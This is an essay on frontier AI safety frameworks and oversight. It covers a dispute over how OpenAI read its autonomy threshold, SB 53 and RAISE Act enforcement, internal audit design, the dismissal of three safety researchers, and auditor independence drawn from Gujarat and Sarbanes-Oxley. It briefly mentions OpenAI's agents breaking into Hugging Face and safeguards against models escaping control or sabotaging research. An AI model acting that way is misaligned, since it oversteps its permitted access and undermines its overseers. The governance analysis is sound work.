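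The two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI had to prove. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability, while conceding that it lacked robust tests and used substitutes. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it might have had to install the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

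The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's staff wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal expert judgments, including the Safety Advisory Group's, had confirmed that the model didn't show long-range autonomy. The system card contains only the company's reading, so an outsider can't tell whether the group wrote down its own interpretation before learning management's, though the group may well have thought the question through for itself.

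California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty, settlement or ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. If the case reaches a judge, SB 53 would excuse a misleading statement about compliance that OpenAI made reasonably and in good faith. It has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework, so the court would have to decide what the framework required.

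In September 2026 the Midas Project made a further allegation against OpenAI, this time involving a dispute over which document applies. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with legal requirements including SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that draws on reporting by Fortune, the new framework provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI published no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies any violation. It had assessed both models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to the gravest risks. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss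 of control. A mandate should therefore name the document and version it refers to.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. He brought the case under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, far below the maximum under SB 53. But OpenAI didn't write the older laws and can't clarify what they mean, an advantage that may matter more than the money. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes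 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

### Whether companies should write their own frameworks

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. Josephine Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that this encourages developers to promise little, because a company that sets itself a demanding standard risks a penalty for missing it. Developers would then write frameworks to minimise findings of non-compliance rather than danger. The act requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but a company can satisfy this requirement whether its assessors are rigorous or merely tick boxes.

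The incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how strongly companies respond to it. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if its safeguards proved inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse this. The timing fits Schwab's argument, but Anthropic linked the change to competition, and its new policy depends on whether it has a significant lead over its rivals. Companies also weakened voluntary commitments before any law enforced them.

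One argument for letting developers write the text is that they see a model's abilities first and can revise a threshold in weeks, while a legislature might take years and write the wrong one into law. Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. A California State Assembly bill analysis quotes him agreeing that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe but calling for a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. When each company writes its own framework, outsiders can also compare the different approaches and learn which work. Even a modest framework gives watchdogs something definite to check. The Midas Project, for example, could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because OpenAI had published a commitment.

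These are good reasons to let a developer write the first draft, but they don't give it a special claim to decide what the draft means once a model is waiting for release. By then the developer has a strong interest in the answer as well as relevant knowledge. Lawmakers can also counter Schwab's incentive by having someone else judge whether the framework is strict enough.

### Drafting the clauses

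The most important drafting choice is the question each body must answer. Schwab distinguishes four questions an assessor might face. Did the company do what its framework describes? Are its measurements of the model's capabilities accurate? Do its safeguards withstand a determined attack? Would the framework, if followed, control the risks it is meant to address? Third-party compliance reviews typically address the first question, so the reviewer judges the company only against its own framework. A body that addresses the fourth can find that a company fully complied with its framework and that the framework is still inadequate. Schwab considers this question the most important and also the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists yet.

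Giving each question to a different body would avoid conflict but lose the benefits of redundancy. The bodies should therefore overlap on the question where a mistake would do the most harm, which is usually whether the model has the dangerous capability, and divide the other questions among themselves.

Each body can use a threshold's stated purpose to interpret it when the wording doesn't settle a case. OpenAI's framework could have included the sentence "This threshold exists so that safeguards are in place before a model could escape our control or sabotage our research." That would have supported OpenAI to some extent, since such a model would probably need autonomy. It would also have supported the Midas Project on proof, because safeguards that arrive only after a company has confirmed the autonomy may arrive too late. A stated purpose won't always lead to one answer, but it prevents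 whoever wrote the threshold from supplying the purpose afterwards.

Quantitative thresholds also leave less room for reinterpretation, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Oversight bodies would still have to interpret the numbers. If a threshold refers to tasks that take 40 hours, someone must decide whether that means 40 hours for a skilled person or for the model, and whether the model has to succeed half the time or nearly always.

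Somebody also has to be able to amend definitions as the technology changes. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53. Any company may propose changes to a statute, because legislators decide whether to adopt them. When a company amends its own framework, it decides alone. A useful compromise is to let the company amend the text but delay the effect:

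> The company may change this definition by publishing the new wording and its reasons. The change applies only to models that begin final testing at least 30 days later. Until then, every body applies the old wording.

Under this clause, OpenAI could have published its "in conjunction with" reading in December and relied on it in February, but it couldn't have relied on a note published with the model. The delay would be a nuisance when a company discovers a mistake in its framework, so the clause might let stricter wording take effect immediately.

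A no-deference clause requires a body to reach its own reading even when another has already published one. *Loper Bright* similarly allows federal judges to learn from an agency's interpretation but requires them to decide for themselves. For a regulator, the clause might read, "The regulator may rely on an auditor's measurements, but must decide for itself what the framework requires and whether the company complied." The regulator could then apply its own definition of "autonomy" without repeating the auditor's two-month test.

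Companies sometimes ask governments to rely on other bodies' frameworks instead. In a letter about California's planned rules, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to consider a developer compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would spare companies from proving the same facts to several governments. But a company can sign a code without following it, and California would no longer judge for itself whether the company had met the state's requirements. The state could spare companies much of the paperwork by accepting documents they had prepared for other governments and judging those documents itself.

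The body also needs a right to add questions, or it can examine only what its client thought to ask about. Schwab points out that the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harms that spread across many incidents, such as large-scale fraud, so a body confined to that definition has no mandate to examine them even when they are foreseeable. Because an unlimited right would let the body keep running up the client's bill, the mandate could reserve a fifth of the audit budget for the body's own questions and let the client object to their cost or security risks but not to their subject.

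Finally, the mandate needs a default for when readings conflict and somebody must act. One option comes from contract law, where the rule of *contra proferentem* lets a court interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Under a similar rule for safety frameworks, the stricter plausible reading would govern until the company amended the text. OpenAI had called its own wording ambiguous, so it would have needed the safeguards. The rule encourages companies to write clearly, but it also gives them another reason to promise less, and a body that invented far-fetched strict readings could hold up every release. To limit such delays, the stricter reading might govern for only 30 days, after which a named decision-maker would have to choose a reading and publish the reasons.

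### One threshold, four mandates

Suppose a framework contains this clause, modelled loosely on the OpenAI dispute: "Before staff use a model that combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the company must have safeguards that would stop it from escaping or sabotaging research." The framework defines long-range autonomy as completing a 40-hour task without human help, and requires the company to assume a model has this ability unless the chance is below 5%. All the figures are invented. The mandates could then look like this.

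| Body | Question | Evidence | Standard of proof | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review team | Does the model have long-range autonomy? | All test results, logs of staff use, interviews | Yes, unless the chance is below 5% | Advises the board committee; an objection delays use for up to 30 days |
| External auditor | Does the model have long-range autonomy? Is the threshold strict enough for its purpose? | Its own tests, the company's raw results, anything else it requests | For autonomy, the same 5% rule; for strictness, more likely than not | Publishes its reading and findings; an objection delays use for up to 30 days |
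| Board committee | Should staff use the model now? | Both reports and any later tests | Management must show that use complies with the framework | Makes the binding decision inside the company, with written reasons |
| Regulator | Did the company break the law, including its duty to follow the framework? | Documents and testimony it can compel, and the auditor's report | More likely than not, proved in court | Sues for a penalty or an order, which binds the company if the court grants it |

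Everyone agrees that the model has high cyber capability, and before testing, both the internal team and the auditor put the chance of long-range autonomy at 30%. The company tests for autonomy and finds no sign of it. The internal team believes that the tests would detect autonomy nine times in ten and never give a false positive. On those assumptions, there was a 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% chance that the model would be autonomous and pass, and a 70% chance that it would not be autonomous and pass. Given the clean result, the chance of autonomy falls to 3/73, or about 4%, and the team clears the model.

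The auditor tries the tests on an older model known to have the ability and concludes that they would detect it only six times in ten. At that rate, the chance that the ability is present after a clean result is 12/82, or about 15%, so the auditor objects. The two bodies disagree about a finding, so they can spend the 30 days running a better test. If it brings the chance below 5%, the auditor can withdraw its objection without changing any of its interpretations.

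Now suppose the model does complete 40-hour tasks, but only when a simple program restarts it every few hours. The internal team counts the restarts as help and says the model falls short of the definition. The auditor thinks "human help" means help from a human, so it says the model meets the definition. No test can settle this disagreement, so the stricter reading governs for 30 days, and then the board committee has to choose. If the committee adopts the internal team's reading, staff may use the model without the safeguards, and the auditor publishes its dissent. The regulator can still adopt the auditor's reading or develop a third one, and ask a court to enforce it. If the court agrees with the regulator, the company has to install the safeguards and may owe a penalty, even if the committee acted in good faith.

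Under the 5% rule, the regulator needs to show only that the company let staff use the model without the safeguards when there was at least a 5% chance that the model was autonomous. The auditor's figure of 15% would help to show this. Without the rule, the regulator would lose on the same evidence if the court read "a model that combines" as meaning one that probably does.

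## Setting up internal review that can disagree with management

An internal team that can delay a model will rarely do so if the managers it delays can dismiss its members. Large companies usually handle this through internal audit, a permanent department whose head reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices an AI developer would face in building one.

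### How internal audit differs from a safety team

A safety team tests models and builds safeguards, and internal audit checks whether the board can rely on that work. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running, while the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells it how far to trust that assessment. If a safety team reports that a model failed 95% of its hacking tests, an internal auditor might ask who chose the tests and whether those people were under pressure to release the model.

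Directors need internal review that can disagree with management because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld information from them. He returned within days, and most of those directors left. Schuett doubts anyone can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome.

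External evaluators are more independent than internal auditors, but they usually work with a company for a limited time. Internal auditors stay, so they can learn how the company really works and check months later whether anyone fixed a problem. Gomez and colleagues leave the question of how to divide work between internal audit, safety teams, external evaluators and the board to future research, so for now each developer has to decide for itself.

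Internal audit standards call for the chief audit executive to coordinate with external auditors and consider relying on their work. This saves effort, but internal audit should use only the external auditor's test results and interpret thresholds itself.

### The main design choices

The chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits, usually for the next twelve months, and the board approves it. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the board should also approve the executive's appointment and removal. If the chief audit executive believes management has accepted too much risk, and talking to management doesn't resolve it, the standards require her to take the matter to the board.

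Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. A model-level audit checks, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities are accurate. A system-level audit checks the controls around the model, such as security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and what information they have. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance-level audits are cheap and last longer, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

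In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a governance audit could have used dated documents and interviews to check whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reached its interpretation independently of management.

**Staffing and outsourcing.** A company can employ its own internal auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or keep a chief audit executive who brings in specialists. Employees know the company and can review its secrets without those secrets leaving the company, but the public may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company must share more secrets with it, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it sells the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option, which they call co-sourcing. A company can also switch later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought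 most of it in-house by 2024.

If an outside firm helps with a company's internal audit, an arrangement called co-sourcing, it shouldn't also be the company's external auditor, because its interpretation would then appear in both reports.

The people best able to audit a safety team are often people who recently left it. Internal audit standards presume that auditors aren't objective about work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a researcher who moved to internal audit might have to sit out the audits of three releases. Where experts are scarce, that is a serious loss and one reason to borrow specialists from outside.

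At the same pace, annual audits are too slow for model-level work, since three models could come out between audits. Quarterly audits would take a lot of the safety team's time. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping annual audits for governance and adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. A dispute over what a threshold means could also trigger a quick review.

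Internal auditors should in principle see everything they need. Gomez and colleagues sort this information into four types: organisation charts and policies, written procedures, evidence of daily practice, and technical material such as model weights. Interviews and incident records are especially important because an auditor who reads only the procedures can't tell whether staff follow them. To protect the most sensitive material, the company can limit how long auditors see it or have them work in a secure room. If it still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check.

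These recommendations come from professional standards, auditing theory, the literature on AI governance and cases mostly from other industries. Gomez and colleagues didn't study a working internal audit department at an AI developer, and their ratings of cost and disruption are judgements rather than measurements. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have both. He also warns that senior management can capture internal audit, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can spot bad practices.

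### Who appoints the existing bodies, and who can stop a release

None of the best-known internal bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic is an internal audit department in this sense, although some do parts of the job.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | No, it recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Yes |
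| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Not directly, but it can elect and remove some directors |
| Anthropic's internal reviewers of risk reports | Anthropic, as their employer | No, they give a written opinion |
| The board committee in the White House Accord | The Accord doesn't specify | The Accord gives it no such power |

The Safety Advisory Group is close to the evidence but has little protection from management. Under the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, the company's leadership appointed the members for one-year terms. A member who often objected could therefore lose her place when her term ended, without being dismissed.

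OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the committee under the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it, and its chair can't sit on the company's board. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, sees early warning signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising enough oversight. The committee also depends on others to tell it when to use its veto, and much of its information comes from company staff.

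Anthropic's trust works more slowly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust to elect a majority of the board over time. The trustees could replace directors who ignored a danger, but the model might already have been released by then. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's internal reviewers have no such power, but their work shows that a company can publish a second opinion from its own staff. In 2025 its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, reviewed a pilot report on the risk that models would sabotage the company. Anthropic published the team's review alongside one by METR.

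A developer could combine these strengths by having internal reviewers report to a committee that can halt a release, and by letting someone other than the chief executive choose its members. The reviewers would still need to be able to talk to people outside the company without risking their jobs.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident. METR had brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs.

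On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, the company suspected three of its researchers of giving an outside researcher information about its model designs. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with that person to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

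OpenAI says the dismissed researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

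The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns and working with outsiders. They had argued against designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access. He says the company told him, only verbally, that he had used "unsanctioned channels" to contact a third party, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal about model design with Greenblatt, but says he had permission and had removed the company's secrets. In NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, he says he thinks the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

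Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

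The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, but a company that had lost a secret would have good reason not to describe it. The timing fits both accounts, because the researchers who argued hardest for outside scrutiny also had the most contact with outsiders, so a leak investigation would probably have reached them early. Korbak calls the disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also erased a record that might have cleared him.

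The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Suppose, for illustration, that ten employees know about a serious problem and each has a 20% chance of telling an auditor. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that anyone speaks up falls to about 18%. A clear explanation of what the three did wrong would have limited this effect, since colleagues would know what to avoid.

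### Which contacts are authorised, and who judges a breach

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the researchers' letter asking OpenAI to explain how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A useful rule would specify which people may talk, about which subjects and through which channels. Balesni says he had permission for the person and the subject, but that permission didn't necessarily cover Signal. Korbak had a similar problem. OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR, and he talked to Greenblatt on both the company's Slack and Signal.

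The rule also needs a default. Anthropic made sharing the default when it gave METR employee-like access on 15 October, a week after the researchers published their letter. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Some categories, including model architectures, are off limits. At least one of the agreements OpenAI signed in November is more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which staff the evaluator Apollo Research may speak to under that agreement.

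Anthropic's default is better for oversight because employees don't need permission to mention something nobody thought to list. But the exception for architectures could cause trouble, because a model's architecture may determine how much of its reasoning people can read, which was Balesni's worry. The company could let staff tell auditors how much of the reasoning is visible, and what dangers follow, without explaining the design that hides the rest.

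Existing whistleblower protections don't clearly cover these conversations, because the recipients they name don't include private auditors. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith, and AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier developer. But the outside bodies that OpenAI names in its summary of the policy are government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. California's SB 53 similarly protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company.

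Somebody also has to judge whether an employee broke the rules. At OpenAI, the security team investigated and the company decided, even though two of the researchers had been helping outsiders examine the company's failures. The security team may have been fair, but it is also one of the teams that handle reports of legal and policy violations under the Raising Concerns Policy, so an employee could report a problem to the people who might later search her phone.

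The board committee that oversees safety is a better judge, provided that management didn't choose its members. It could hire an outside investigator who reports only to the committee. The mandate might read:

> Reviewers named in the annex may discuss the listed subjects with the listed auditors, through the company's recorded channel, without asking a manager. If the company suspects a breach, it may suspend a reviewer's access at once. Only the board committee may find that a breach occurred or remove the reviewer, and it must give the reviewer its reasons in writing.

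### Safeguards that also protect secrets

Each safeguard for reviewers creates a confidentiality problem that the company will reasonably want solved.

A protected channel lets reviewers contact auditors without a manager listening in, but someone could use it to leak a model's design. The company can keep a complete record that neither side can delete, and store it with a custodian who opens it only when the committee approves a specific request. Security staff could still block large files automatically. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Interviews like these also need a record, and a short signed note of each one would show later what the employee had disclosed. Staff who fear being identified need a separate anonymous line. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying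 to identify people who used its line, and leak investigators should have to follow the same rule.

If only the board can remove a reviewer, a manager can't fire her for an unwelcome finding. But a reviewer who really is leaking information would keep her access until the directors met. Management should therefore be able to suspend her immediately, as long as another reviewer takes over her work and the committee must confirm or lift the suspension within, say, ten days. Without these conditions, management could suspend her just long enough to release the model. The board should also control pay cuts and transfers, because a company can get rid of a reviewer by giving her a different job.

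A written dissent gives the committee a reviewer's reasons in her own words. If it describes an unfixed vulnerability or a dangerous test result, she can put those details in a sealed annex for the committee and any auditor cleared to see it. The main text would still explain how she interpreted the threshold, which rarely requires revealing sensitive details.

Company lawyers may dislike written dissents because a regulator can demand them and use them in court, and may encourage reviewers to raise objections by phone instead. To prevent this, the mandate can require every reviewer to file a written interpretation before every release, even when she agrees with management. The committee would then notice if one was missing.

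## Choosing, paying and replacing external auditors

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor and pays its fee. An external auditor that has written down its own interpretation of a threshold may still soften it for fear that the company will hire someone else next year. The best evidence of what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

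### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes seemingly strict rules: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average payment was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

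The experiment ran for two years from 2009 and covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers and the regulator picked about half the plants at random and changed their audits in four ways.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
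- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places again for a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

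The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some of these plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

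About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much pollution fell.

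Every reformed plant received all the reforms, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The sample was too small to test each one separately. There are some hints, such as a jump in reported pollution when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers introduced that pay for all the reformed plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without improving their audits. Back-checks have less effect while plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still get hired. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. An AI company that adopts only central payment therefore can't cite the Gujarat results as proof that it will work.

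The old system already had certificates, a limit on how long a firm could stay and a threat of removal, and false reports were still common. But the regulator's review of audits was mostly a formality, so certificates might prevent more false reports where someone enforces them.

### What would carry over to AI

Pollution auditors compare a number with a legal limit, so a back-check that finds a very different number usually points to an error or a lie. AI auditors also have to interpret the limit. Suppose an auditor and a back-checker measure the same increase in coding speed but reach opposite conclusions, because the auditor applies the "any major task" reading from the earlier example and the back-checker applies the "whole programme" reading. If the auditor's bonus depended on matching the back-checker's conclusion, the auditor would soon learn to use the back-checker's reading, and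 their interpretations would consolidate. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore depend only on measurements, such as test scores and task times.

Random assignment is also harder in a small market. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and few organisations can test a frontier model securely. Suppose only three auditors qualify, and they miss 10%, 20% and 40% of problems. A developer that wants an easy audit will choose the third, and a lottery would reduce the expected miss rate from 40% to about 23%. But the lottery would make the audit worse for a developer that wants a rigorous one and would have chosen the first auditor. An informed regulator could assign auditors better than either the developer or a lottery, provided that it didn't pick them for sharing its own interpretation.

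An AI auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where starting a new relationship is expensive, as in financial auditing.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The United States reformed financial auditing after Enron, an energy-trading company that had hidden debts and overstated its profits, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other services. A partner who objected to Enron's accounts would have put both incomes at risk, though the fees don't prove that Andersen was lenient with Enron to keep the consulting business. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so its external auditors had to judge their colleagues' work. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice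 by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, companies still pay for their own audits, but an auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial software or run its internal audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. The lead partner on an audit must hand over after five years, although the firm can stay for decades. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress didn't require it.

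Rotating partners within a firm does little to bring in a new interpretation. The new partner may question her predecessor's judgements, but she uses the same manual and takes hard questions to the same technical department. A different firm would bring a different manual, but it would lack much of what the old firm had learned about the client.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Large audit firms had previously reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review at about the time Enron collapsed. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards and re-examines selected audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints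 the board's members and approves its standards and budget, and Congress has considered merging the board into the SEC. Fees on public companies originally funded the board, so no audit firm could withhold its inspector's funding.

Inspections can make auditors more careful, but they can also make them all think alike, because firms learn what inspectors expect and write it into their manuals. A body that inspects the auditors of AI developers should check whether an auditor gathered enough evidence and gave reasons for its interpretation. It shouldn't mark the auditor down for preferring a different, defensible interpretation.

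### Auditors that the developer hires

Brundage and colleagues propose something close to the Sarbanes-Oxley model for AI. They would require disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, because auditors couldn't win business by asking for less access or promising a shorter audit. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation.

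Under this plan a developer could still choose the auditor whose interpretation it liked best, since two firms working on identical terms can interpret "substantial" differently. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors' dependence on their clients is a problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. Cooling-off periods also reduce the number of available auditors in a field with few experts. Suppose 200 people are qualified to audit frontier models and 40 of them move between developers and auditors each year. A two-year ban on all audit work could keep up to 80 of them from auditing at any one time. A narrower rule would stop a former OpenAI researcher from auditing OpenAI for two years but let her audit Google straight away.

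*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, considers a more limited job, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. It sets out "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" versions of such a review. Since adoption is voluntary, the company would normally choose, pay and replace the reviewer unless it agreed to give up some of that control. Reviews could also create security risks, add costs and damage a company's reputation, and the paper suggests reducing these problems by borrowing practices from other industries. The risk to reputation is also a reason to distrust a voluntary system, because the companies with the most to hide have the most to lose from a review. Still, a company can start a review immediately, and checking compliance requires less time and access than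 judging the whole framework.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, favours third-party assessments "where appropriate". It thinks they can complement but not replace a developer's internal processes. Its report describes developers choosing the timing and depth of assessments that are most likely to produce useful results. A model far below a danger threshold may need only a few targeted checks, while one near the threshold may need an assessor to test it with different methods. Few organisations can do this work well, so it makes sense to use them where the danger is greatest.

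The developer decides when an assessment is appropriate, but the auditor should often be the one to judge whether a model is near a threshold. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a company that believed its model lacked long-range autonomy might have seen no need for an outside test of autonomy. Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on what triggers an assessment. For example, an assessor might examine any model that scores more than half the threshold on a published test, or that took more computing power to train than any model the assessor had already examined.

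The Forum also describes assessors who supply extra expertise or staff for a developer's internal testing, and says developers may combine this with independent checks. If one firm does both for the same model, it audits work it helped to produce, as Andersen did. A developer can hire different firms for the two jobs, or at least ensure that the firm that designed a test doesn't also judge whether it was good enough.

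### Licensed verifiers

Other proposals would have the state license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety outcomes and private regulators work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a related system of "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Supporters think private verifiers can understand the technology better than a government agency and update their standards faster.

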